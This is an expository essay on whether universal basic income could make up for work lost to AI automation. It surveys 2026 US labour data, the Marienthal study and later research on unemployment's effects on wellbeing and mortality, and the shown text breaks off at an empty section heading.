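# Whether income can make up for work lost to automation, and the case for and against universal basic income

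## The dispute and the terms it uses

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every resident or citizen individually, with no means test or work requirement. Its advocates have usually defended it on grounds of poverty, freedom or fairness. Another argument is that if machines take over a person's work, a payment that does not depend on having a job could replace the lost wage. Andrew Yang ran on that argument in the 2020 US Democratic primaries, and some politicians and heads of AI companies have revived it since 2025.

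Displaced workers are people who lose their jobs because nobody needs the work any longer, not because of their own conduct. Besides a wage, they also lose social standing, company, a routine and some sense of being useful, and it is far from obvious that a cash payment replaces any of these.

People who argue about UBI and automation tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a secure income would soften the loss of meaning and status for displaced workers. The second is that elites have resisted redistribution in the past, so workers will not get that income. "Elites" here means both very wealthy people, such as the main shareholders of AI companies, and the officeholders who write tax law. Redistribution means taxes and transfers that move income or wealth from richer to poorer people.

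Money might protect someone's standing by keeping them out of visible hardship. If everybody receives the payment, then receiving it marks nobody as a failure, as the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner point out in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). But they also think that UBI, while it gives people cash, safety and autonomy, does not by itself supply meaning, social inclusion, status or a structure for the day. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and other groups who live without ordinary jobs or could do so. They call purely material measures such as UBI "valuable but highly insufficient".

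The claim about elites is an argument from precedent, and its weak point is the inference from past to future. Even if elites have fought redistribution for centuries, they may give way next time out of fear, or because the payment would cost them relatively less than it once did. They may also have given way more often than the claim implies.

Whether governments will ever pay a UBI and whether the money would make up for lost work are separate questions. A parliament could pass a generous UBI and find five years later that former truck drivers have enough money but are miserable. Or trials could show beyond doubt that cash restores people's sense of purpose, and governments might still never pay it. Good trial results therefore don't rebut the claim that the income will never come, and the history of taxation is no evidence of what money does for a person who has lost a job.

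The one connection between the two claims is the size of the payment. Private-sector employees in the United States earned an average of $38.10 an hour and worked an average of 34.4 hours a week in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), or roughly $5,700 a month before tax. A UBI of $1,000 a month would replace less than a fifth of that. Elites might well agree to a payment because it was small, and it might then be too small to cushion anyone.

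### What counts as a universal basic income

In the definition, "cash" rules out vouchers and free services, and "regular" rules out a single lump sum. Because the payment goes to individuals rather than households, a spouse's salary does not reduce it. "Universal" means that everyone in the eligible population gets it, including the rich. Governments still have to decide who is eligible, and Kasy and Lehner warn in their Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief that a residency rule could in practice exclude more people than the work-history rules of older benefits do. "Unconditional" means that nobody has to prove poverty, look for work or show that a machine took their job. The definition sets no amount, so a payment of $50 a month would qualify.

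Several other policies get confused with UBI or compete with it for the same money:

- A guaranteed income trial is an experiment that pays regular, unconditional cash to a selected group for a limited time. It is not universal, and the recipients know that the money will stop.
- A negative income tax pays people whose income falls below a set level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more.
- Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job a share of their former wage (the replacement rate), usually for some months, and usually on condition that they have a work record and are looking for another job.
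- A job guarantee is a standing public offer of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one.

In theory, the negative income tax is the policy most similar to UBI. Suppose a government pays everyone $1,000 a month and taxes all earnings at 25%. Someone who earns nothing is $1,000 better off, someone who earns $4,000 a month pays $1,000 in tax and breaks even, and anyone who earns more is a net payer. A negative income tax with the same guarantee and the same rate leaves each of them with the same amount of money. The two policies differ in administration. Under UBI, a person who loses a job is already receiving the payment, whereas under a negative income tax the payment comes only after the tax office learns that the person's income has dropped.

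Advocates of UBI think this matters a good deal in the case of AI. *UBI was already justified*, an essay from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), argues that no office could reliably decide who counts as displaced by AI. A laid-off employee might qualify, but it is less clear whether a freelancer whose rates collapse or a graduate who never gets a first job would. Payments limited to people harmed by AI already exist on a small scale. Two American nonprofits run an "AI Dividend" that pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. The organisers hope to expand it with donations from AI companies.

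### How far AI had displaced workers by late 2026

Totals for the American economy showed very little displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, whose desk work AI might be expected to threaten first, it was 2.4%, down from 2.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and that the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000 in early November, the lowest in the history of the series.

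Unemployment fell even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs in November 2026 than a year before, because the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by about a million. It would be hard to attribute the shrinkage to AI, since the share of adults in the labour force had barely changed since January, and only 328,000 people had stopped looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them.

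Employers attribute a modest number of layoffs to AI. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs that companies announced between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That three-and-a-half-year total is about an eighth of the layoffs that American employers made in September alone.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps its own monthly tally, which varies widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May and 1,265 in October. The figure rose to 20,992 in November, bringing the total for the year to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The companies citing AI now included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to remarks by Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, in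 Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But announced cuts for all reasons totaled 692,510 by the end of November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

These tallies probably miss some jobs lost to automation and wrongly include others. They leave out hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. They also rely on companies' own explanations, and a company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or wants to free up cash to buy AI hardware, has an obvious reason to attribute its layoffs to automation. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), suggests that both motives are at work. Announced cuts are also only plans, and may take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that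 it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

The clearest sign of trouble is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The headline figure combines these changes: young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of that gap is due to growth in the other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers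 arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they fired more.

The evidence that AI caused the employment gap for young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports two findings that favour an AI cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it appears where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it as an aid. But the paper also reports that the gap shrinks after allowing for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in its payroll sample than in national surveys.

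Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the gap in public data. They took the change in young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, then subtracted the same figure for older workers. Government employment records by industry gave a relative decline of about 16%. The national household survey gave about 12%, but this dropped to 2%, indistinguishable from zero, when they gave every small group of workers equal weight. The same calculation also gives declines of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, before generative AI chatbots were available, which weakens the case that AI caused the recent decline. One difference is that older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those earlier periods, but have not this time. This suggests that AI may play a role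 now but doesn't prove it, and Meng and Chen don't claim that it does.

Some of the disagreement between measures is about cause, and some is about what each one counts. The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who gives up and enrols in another degree. It has also risen across occupations since 2022, by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 in the least exposed, according to SIEPR, which looks like a general softening rather than an effect of AI. Timing also makes the cause harder to identify. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and two studies cited in the SIEPR brief date the slowdown in hiring for exposed occupations to those eight months. The evidence from outside the United States is similar. The *International AI Safety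 Report 2026* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no discernible effect on total employment, and a British one that found firms with high exposure slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors.

Most of the young people in these studies never got a job, so they are not displaced workers. Unemployment insurance replaces a share of former pay and therefore has little to offer them, while a UBI would reach them automatically. This seems to be the best argument for universality that the 2026 figures provide. Most existing research is on people who lose jobs, so it may apply only loosely to the present pattern.

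The calm in the job market may not last. Lichtenberg cites Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. He expects the losses to be concentrated in downturns, much as routine clerical and factory jobs disappeared during past recessions and did not come back. Goldman forecasts no recession for 2027.

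### How researchers measure wellbeing

A researcher's conclusion about whether income makes up for lost work can depend on what they choose to measure. Chan and colleagues distinguish between several things that people usually just call happiness.

Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. People compare their life with how they think it ought to be going, so the rating is sensitive to status. Daily mood is what people feel from hour to hour. In one common method, they divide the previous day into episodes and rate how happy, tense or tired they felt in each. Purpose is measured with separate questions about whether life seems meaningful and whether the person is growing or directing their own affairs. Distress questionnaires such as the GHQ-12, which has twelve items, screen for signs of anxiety and depression. A bad score means that someone may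 be ill, but it is not a diagnosis.

Unemployment can affect these measures differently. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people's daily mood often holds steady while their life satisfaction and mental health fall sharply. Researchers who asked only about mood might conclude that losing a job does little harm.

Because the scales differ, researchers usually convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary in a population. As an invented but plausible example, suppose life satisfaction averages 7 out of 10 with an SD of 2, and losing a job lowers it by 0.5 SD, or one point. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who started exactly in the middle of the population would now score higher than about 31% of people instead of 50%. Now suppose a monthly payment raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.1 SD, or 0.2 points. That would make up a fifth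 of the drop from losing a job. Everyone might gain a little, or one recipient in five might gain a whole point and the other four nothing.

That last step is valid only if both studies used the same measure on similar people. A payment that raises daily mood by 0.1 SD does not make up a fifth of a 0.5 SD fall in life satisfaction. The spread of scores also matters. If scores among long-term unemployed people had an SD of 1 point instead of 2, the same 0.2-point gain would be 0.2 SD instead of 0.1 and look twice as large.

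## Theories of what a job provides and what money can replace

### A village without work

Most theories of what people lose along with a job go back to a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna. The village grew up around a textile mill that closed in 1929. When researchers arrived at the end of 1931, only one family in five had anyone in regular work, and three-quarters lived on unemployment relief. Incomes had dropped to about a quarter of normal wages.

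Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal* (1933), set out to combine statistics with close observation of daily life. The team kept records on all 478 families, took life histories from 62 people and had 80 people fill in time sheets, according to the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020). The researchers also handed out clothes and ran a sewing class and a medical service, partly to help and partly to collect data. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, recalls that once the sewing class was popular, the team continued it only in return for the women's household accounts.

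The villagers had given up even things that cost little or nothing. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had abolished its borrowing fee and recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, despite a special rate for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27%, although it cost more than twice the special rate. Many Marxists of the time expected mass unemployment to produce revolt. The researchers, many of them socialists, found resignation instead, so their political hopes are unlikely to explain the finding.

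Near the end of their stay, the researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so they hid at a window and counted how often people stopped. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with five of 32 women. Unemployed men who had to account for their day hour by hour could remember very little of it. For part of his morning, one wrote only, "In the meantime midday comes around." The women had been through the same mill closure and were just as poor, but they had a household to run and kept their sense of time. This contrast is the best evidence in the book that routine matters separately from money. It isn't decisive, since unemployment may also have been more shameful for men.

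Jahoda and colleagues judged 23% of the families "unbroken" (still making plans and looking for work), 70% "resigned" and 7% "broken", which covered both the despairing and the apathetic. Monthly income per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, averaged 34 schillings in unbroken families, 30 in resigned ones, 25 among the despairing and 19 among the apathetic. Five schillings could be the difference between having the children's shoes mended and keeping the children at home. Of the 33 poorest households, 28 were poor because of the relief rules or the size of the family, and only five because a husband had run away and taken to drink or crime, which suggests that apathy was not the main cause of the poverty.

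Kasy and Lehner (2023) note in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, their evaluation of a modern job guarantee in the same place, that the original study had no control group. Lazarsfeld conceded in 1971 that the team's sampling was probably never very good and that they had made up their categories by intuition. Sixty people, most of them under 40, had also emigrated since 1930, so the researchers probably missed some of the most energetic villagers. The biggest difficulty for the question of income is that the villagers lost their work and most of their money together, so the study cannot show how they would have fared if unemployed on full pay.

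### Lost routine or lost money

Marie Jahoda spent decades turning these observations into a theory, which she set out most fully in a book on employment and unemployment (Jahoda (1982)). She borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Robert Merton. The manifest function of a job is the wage, which is why people say they work. Its latent functions are things that nobody took the job to get. She listed five:

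- a timetable for the day and week
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a part in some purpose larger than one's own
- status and an identity
- activity that somebody else requires

The compulsion in the last item matters to the whole theory because someone who needs the wage has to get up, travel, meet people and finish things, whether or not they feel like it. Hobbies and volunteering can supply the same experiences, but the person must organise them every day without anyone expecting them to. Jahoda thought that only a few people could manage this for long. If she was right, a generous UBI would replace the wage but also weaken the pressure that brought people the other five benefits of work.

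The psychologist David Fryer objected in 1986 that this account makes unemployed people too passive. He argued that people plan and act for themselves, and that unemployment hurts mainly because poverty and an uncertain future stop them from doing so. For example, one man in Marienthal wrote 130 job applications in his first year without work and received no replies. By the time the researchers met him, he had stopped applying and worried about the cost of postage. Jahoda would say he lost hope because he had lost his routine, while Fryer would say he could no longer afford to keep trying.

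People stopped borrowing books from the free library, which looks like evidence for Jahoda because a lack of money cannot directly explain it, though hunger and worry might. A woman who had once read most of the collection told the team that people had other problems these days.

Jahoda accepted that income matters. She also studied unemployed people in Monmouthshire, Wales, in 1937 and 1938, and found them considerably less distressed than the people of Marienthal. According to Burchell and Wood's *Unemployment and well-being*, she attributed this mainly to larger and more permanent unemployment benefits. Permanence is important for Fryer's theory too, because a modest income that people know will continue is easier to plan around than a larger one that may stop.

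Later researchers tested the theory with questionnaires, and Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) pooled the results in a meta-analysis, *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*. Employed people reported more of all five latent benefits than unemployed people. Each benefit predicted mental health even after the researchers controlled for the others and for money, so neither Jahoda's list nor Fryer's emphasis on poverty seems to be enough alone. The five benefits and money together explained 19% of the variation in mental health.

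Those are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since depressed people tend to withdraw from company and activity. Burchell and Wood cite a German study that addressed this problem by following people over time. When people's latent benefits fell, their mental health was usually worse six months later, but after a year or more the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

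Retired people are a bigger problem for Jahoda's theory. Paul and colleagues found that they lack the latent benefits of work almost as much as unemployed people do. Yet retirees who left work by choice generally report high wellbeing, according to the review by Chan and colleagues. This suggests that losing a timetable and workmates is not enough to make most people miserable. Part of the harm must come from something specific to unemployment, and status is the obvious candidate.

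### The norm to work and the income ladder

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed in 2000 that people care about living up to the ideals of the social category they belong to, as well as about goods and leisure. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, applied this to unemployment. They split a person's wellbeing into an ordinary part, which depends on consumption and free time, and an identity part, I, which depends on the person's category and on whether they meet its norm. People of working age are supposed to have a job and retired people are not, so:

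I(working age, employed) > I(working age, not employed)

I(working age, employed) = I(retirement age, not employed)

The first line means that unemployed people lose wellbeing for as long as they are out of work, even if they have enough income and leisure. The second line explains why pensioners don't. It also implies that unemployed people should become more satisfied when they retire, even if their income and routine stay the same. Later researchers could test this prediction.

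Identity theory can also explain why unemployment lowers life satisfaction more than it lowers daily mood. A 45-year-old can enjoy a walk on a Tuesday afternoon and still think that someone of that age should be at work. In Marienthal, 52% of the men who filled in time sheets gave their occupation as "unemployed". Younger men just out of an apprenticeship and men over fifty were more likely to name their old trade.

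If unemployment hurts people because it breaks a social norm of working, it should hurt less where fewer people follow that norm. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa in which the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people narrows as regional unemployment rises. This suggests that the norm matters, but other things could also narrow the gap. Where unemployment is high, people with jobs worry more about losing them, which would lower their wellbeing. The unemployed in such places are also a broader group, and a smaller share of them lost their jobs through illness or other personal problems.

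Blame seems to matter as well. Burchell and Wood describe a European study of people aged 50 to 65 in which unemployed men were less depressed if their workplace had closed than if they had lost their job for another reason. The researchers' explanation is that a man who loses his job along with all his colleagues clearly hasn't failed personally. This is mildly encouraging for workers displaced by AI, at least if employers shut whole departments, but less so for graduates whom many companies reject individually.

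Status may also depend on how people compare with their peers. *Relative deprivation in the labor market* (Verme, 2017) discusses the view that people judge their position against a reference group, so the same circumstances can feel tolerable in one group and humiliating in another. Jahoda and colleagues similarly warned that where only some people lose their jobs, despair might set in at a higher income than it did in Marienthal, where almost everyone was poor.

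UBI can raise the incomes of people without jobs while leaving them at the bottom of the income ranking. Suppose three neighbours earn $0, $2,000 and $4,000 a month, and the government pays everyone $1,000 and taxes earnings at 25%. They end up with $1,000, $2,500 and $4,000. The person without a job is much better off and the gap between top and bottom shrinks by a quarter, but the order stays the same. The payment therefore helps if people care about the size of the gap, but if they care only about whether they are last, no equal payment of any size would help. A benefit that replaced the jobless neighbour's old wage, and went only to people who had lost jobs, would restore their former rank.

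A universal payment may carry no stigma of its own, but the neighbours can still see who leaves for work in the morning.

### Whether a good life needs paid work

Philosophers disagree about how much to regret this loss. Philippe Van Parijs, the best-known academic defender of UBI, argues in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that freedom requires both the legal right and the means to do what one might want. On this view, someone who must accept any job or go hungry isn't really free to refuse a bad one. Kasy and Lehner argue in their Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief that workers who can afford to quit have more bargaining power, even if they stay. A payment can therefore improve the jobs of people who keep working.

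The standard objection, based on reciprocity, is that people who work should not have to support those who could work but choose to surf all day. Van Parijs replies that good jobs are scarce and give the people who hold them an advantage that others would gladly take. Taxing that advantage and sharing the revenue equally, he argues, compensates those who went without. Automation strengthens this reply, because it is odd to accuse people of shirking when there are too few jobs. But it also makes his main argument less relevant, because the freedom to refuse a bad job is worth most to people who have one or have been offered one, and displaced workers usually complain that nobody is offering them a job.

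John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about technology, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most paid work is bad for people and that a society should welcome its end, provided it shares the proceeds. But he worries about how automation affects achievement. In a 2021 article, Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that an achievement must come partly from a person's own skill and effort, so someone who supervises a machine while it does the difficult part achieves little. They call this an achievement gap. Money can't close the gap, which can also affect people who still have jobs.

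As a remedy, Danaher suggests that people pursue games and other self-chosen challenges, where the difficulty is the point. A chess player, for example, doesn't mind that a phone plays better. Judging by Jahoda's list, these pursuits might not give people the sense of being useful to somebody else.

Even if a society without work could be a good one, people would have to live through the transition. Scripter discusses meaning during that period in a 2026 article in *AI and Society*. Norms may change more slowly than jobs disappear. Chan and colleagues expect the norm that people should work to persist in the short run, especially if some people lose their jobs while their neighbours keep theirs. The first people displaced would then suffer most. Chan and colleagues also complain, fairly, that philosophers rarely look closely at people who already live without jobs.

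Much paid work is not especially meaningful. The anthropologist David Graeber argued that many jobs are pointless even to the people who do them. Burchell and Wood report the criticism that Jahoda treated all employment as good for people and paid little attention to the quality of jobs. She did acknowledge that a job can have too rigid a timetable, an unacceptable purpose or too little status. Someone in a job like that could well be better off losing it and keeping the income.

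Marienthal shows that a job can be damaging and dull and still supply something that people have trouble finding elsewhere. The mill filled workers' lungs with dust, and the local doctor had once counted 90% of them as potential tuberculosis cases. Adults' health improved in the early days of unemployment. Yet many of the women wanted to go back, even though they used to be up half the night doing housework after their shift. They said money wasn't the only reason, because they also missed the company and the change of scene.

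### Adding up the losses

Sage, in *Reversing the Negative Experience of Unemployment* (2017), argues that these theories are less rivals than parts of one account. On the basis of interviews with twelve people in England who were unemployed or had recently been so, he describes unemployment as a loss of agency, of the functions of work and of social status. A simple sum captures much the same idea:

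Loss of wellbeing = M × (1 − r) + B × (1 − s) + N(u)

M is the harm from losing the whole wage, and r is the replacement rate, from 0 to 1. This term includes the loss of agency that Fryer describes, to the extent that money restores it. B is the harm from losing the latent benefits, and s is the share of them that the person finds elsewhere. N is the harm from breaking the norm that people should work, and it falls as u, the share of working-age people without jobs, rises. Setting r to 1 removes the first term but doesn't change the others.

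In this example with invented numbers, losing a job lowers life satisfaction by one point out of ten in a town where few people are unemployed. Each theory divides that point differently. The last column assumes that the norm is half as strong once half the town is jobless.

| Theory | Lost income | Lost latent benefits | Broken norm | Loss left after full income replacement | Same, with half the town jobless |
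|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fryer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Jahoda | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Identity | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Fully replacing lost income repairs 80% of the damage under Fryer's theory and 30% under the other two. A trial that only gave people money therefore couldn't distinguish Jahoda's theory from identity theory. Distinguishing them would require changing something else, such as the number of jobless neighbours, or providing a daily activity that supplied the latent benefits without counting as a job. With full income and all the latent benefits restored, the remaining loss would be 0.1 under Jahoda's theory and 0.6 under identity theory.

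For someone who had earned the average American private-sector wage, a UBI of $1,000 a month would put r at about 0.18, which would restore 0.14 of a point under Fryer's theory and 0.05 under the others. That is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that every dollar helps equally. The first $1,000 a month may prevent an eviction, which the fifth probably doesn't do. The psychologist Peter Warr compared money to a vitamin, because a shortage does harm but above a certain level more of it adds nothing.

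The terms also overlap in practice. Before the mill closed, people from Marienthal went to the theatre in Vienna and to their football club's away matches. They stopped partly because they could no longer afford to go. Money can buy back some company and activity, so a higher r may also raise s. The weights surely differ between people too. Sage cites research in which unemployment hurt Swedish women more than Irish women, apparently because paid work was more central to the Swedish women's identity.

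Rank theories need a different third term, because rank depends on who else receives the money. The table below shows what each theory would predict if it were the main explanation.

| Change in a jobless person's situation | Fryer: poverty limits agency | Jahoda: lost latent benefits | Identity: broken norm | Rank: lower income position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit replaces their full former wage | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |
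| Everyone receives the same payment | Gain grows with the amount | Small gain | Small gain | No gain in rank, though gaps may narrow |
| The payment has a known end date | Much smaller gain than from a permanent one | Little difference | Little difference | Gain ends with the payment |
| Unpaid activity with a timetable, company and a purpose | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain, unless others count it as work | No gain |
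| A guaranteed job that pays no more than the benefit | Small gain | Large gain | Large gain, if others see it as a real job | No gain |
| Many neighbours lose their jobs too | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain, if the neighbours are the reference group |
| Retirement on the same income and routine | No gain | No gain | Large gain | Little gain, unless other pensioners become the reference group |

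## Studies that follow people who lose their jobs

### How large the harm is

Unemployed people have worse mental health than people with jobs. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, pooled 237 studies that compared the two groups at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. The average gap was 0.51 standard deviations. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people.

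Some of that gap exists before anyone loses a job, because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose work and take longer to find it again. Paul and Moser thought this effect was weak, and concluded from the longitudinal studies and from factory closures that unemployment does cause distress. But Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022) note in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* that when the same people moved from work into unemployment, their symptoms worsened by only 0.19 standard deviations on average.

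Gedikli and colleagues updated the evidence with 29 longitudinal studies from rich countries, published between 1990 and 2020. Unemployed people scored 0.32 standard deviations (SD) lower on wellbeing. The few studies that measured change found that life satisfaction fell by 0.28 SD when people lost their jobs. That is roughly half a point out of ten on a scale with an SD of 2. The effects varied considerably between studies, and in some places the true effect may be close to zero.

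The gap was much larger, at 0.76 SD, among people who had been out of work for more than a year or two, although it drops to 0.53 without the least comparable estimates. For some of them, wellbeing probably fell further the longer they went without work. But Gedikli and colleagues also found that poor wellbeing predicted later unemployment more strongly than unemployment predicted later poor wellbeing, so those still jobless after two years include many who were already struggling.

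Both reviews found that unemployment hurt men more than women. Paul and Moser also found more distress among people from blue-collar jobs than from white-collar ones, which is mildly reassuring if AI mainly threatens desk work. Picchio and Ubaldi (2022), in *Unemployment and Health*, pooled 327 results and found a small negative average effect on health. They also found signs that journals favour striking results from two of the research designs that economists trust most to establish cause, so the largest published effects may be exaggerated.

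### Deaths after plant closures

When a plant closes, healthy and sick workers alike lose their jobs, so studying closures avoids much of the bias that arises when poor health makes people more likely to be dismissed. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) used records covering everyone in Denmark to identify 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 who had worked steadily for years and whose private-sector workplace closed between 1986 and 2002. They compared these men with men at plants that were not shrinking, weighting the comparison group to match the displaced men in age, pay, education, industry, family and past hospital stays.

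In the year of the closure 120 of the displaced men died. At the comparison group's death rate, about 65 would have.

| Period, starting with the year of closure | Deaths per 1,000 displaced men | Deaths per 1,000 similar men | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.6 | 2.0 | 84% |
| First 4 years | 13.7 | 10.1 | 36% |
| First 10 years | 40.2 | 34.2 | 17% |
| First 20 years | 116.7 | 105.6 | 10% |

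The relative increase shrinks over time, but the number of extra deaths keeps growing, from fewer than 2 per 1,000 men in the first year to 11 per 1,000 after twenty years. If the closures had killed only men who would have died soon anyway, the extra deaths would have disappeared from the totals within a few years.

The extra deaths came mainly from heart and circulatory disease, suicide and alcohol. Suicide was about four times as common in the first year, though that figure is based on only 15 deaths. Browning and Heinesen found no clear effect on cancer. This supports their method, because if the closing plants had employed sicker men, cancer deaths would probably have been higher too.

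Studies in other countries also found higher death rates after job loss, but they differ on how long the effect lasts. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs. Their death rate was 50% to 100% higher in the year after displacement and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, which uses Dutch records, found that a firm's closure raised older men's risk of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, apparently through stress and changes in lifestyle. A Swedish study cited by Browning and Heinesen found increased mortality in the first four years but no increase after that.

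These results come mostly from men with steady careers, so they may not apply well to a graduate who never gets hired. They also can't be used to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money, because the men lost both.

### Worse lives, similar days

Unemployment affects how people feel from hour to hour much less than it affects how they rate their lives. In 2008, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg for *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009). Participants went through the previous day episode by episode, rating eight feelings in each, and then rated their lives as a whole. Employees rated their lives at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and unemployed people at 4.6. The researchers calculated a mood score for the day by subtracting the average rating for bad feelings from the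 average for good ones and weighting each episode by its length. Employees scored 4.23 and unemployed people 4.24.

Two effects cancelled out. Unemployed people enjoyed nearly every activity less, from meals to television. If employees had kept their own schedule but felt as unemployed people did in everything outside work, their score would have dropped by 0.45. But employees spent nearly six hours of the average day at work, the activity during which they felt worst. Unemployed people spent those hours on other things, including seeing friends, and this better mix of activities raised their score by 0.46. On Sundays, when few employees were working, employees felt better than the unemployed.

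The gap of 2.5 points in life satisfaction is about five times the fall found in studies that follow people over time, and it isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of losing a job. The unemployed participants had been out of work for a long time and had less education. Most of the people the interviewers approached didn't take part, and the two groups were recruited in different ways. The unemployed participants' household income was also less than a third of the employees', at €888 a month compared with €2,974, which makes the similar moods more surprising.

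Other surveys have less positive results. Krueger and Mueller (2012), in *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment*, found that unemployed Americans were sadder than employed ones on an average day, and that their sadness fell when they found work. Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Replication*, reanalysed American data and found that unemployed people reported more sadness and pain than employed people but did no worse on any other emotion in the survey. In British data, they found that unemployed people enjoyed their day more on average. But in the American data, people who lost a job involuntarily felt worse than people who had quit or had just started looking for work. Averages across all unemployed people therefore probably understate how bad displaced workers feel.

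The best evidence on timing comes from a monthly survey of Germans who had jobs but were likely to lose them. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) compared people's last month in work with their first month out of it. Among those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures, satisfaction with life and with income fell, but mood and measures of purpose did not. People showed little sign of adapting over the next few months.

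The result for purpose doesn't fit Jahoda's theory well. If a job gives people a share in a larger purpose, losing it ought to lower their sense of purpose fairly quickly. The drop may take longer than a few months, or it may already have happened while they waited for the dismissal letter. This is less of a problem for identity theory, because a person breaks the norm that people should work from the first day without a job.

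### Whether the harm ends with a new job

Economists call a loss of life satisfaction that remains after someone finds work again "scarring". The evidence conflicts. Lawes and colleagues cite two studies that found scarring (Clark and colleagues, 2001; Hetschko and colleagues, 2019) and one that did not (Zhou and colleagues, 2019).

Whether people have recovered from losing a job depends on which earlier period is used for comparison, because life satisfaction is often low years before the loss. Someone might rate life at 7.5 while the firm is doing well, 7.0 in the last year before it closes, 6.3 while unemployed and 7.0 in a new job. This person has recovered fully compared with the last year at the old firm, but is still half a point below the good years. That gap would not prove that unemployment did lasting harm, since a divorce or an illness could have caused the drop from 7.5 to 7.0.

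The deaths in Denmark and Pennsylvania suggest that some harm lasts for decades, but those figures combine men who found new jobs with men who didn't.

Whether UBI would help depends on what causes the scars. One possibility is fear of losing the next job. Lawes and colleagues cite a German study in which unemployed people with good prospects of finding work were more satisfied with life than employed people who thought they would probably lose their jobs. If fear is the main cause, a permanent payment might help people even after they return to work, when unemployment insurance has stopped. A payment would also help if the new job pays less, but it would do little for someone whose confidence never recovered from the dismissal.

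### How much of the harm runs through income

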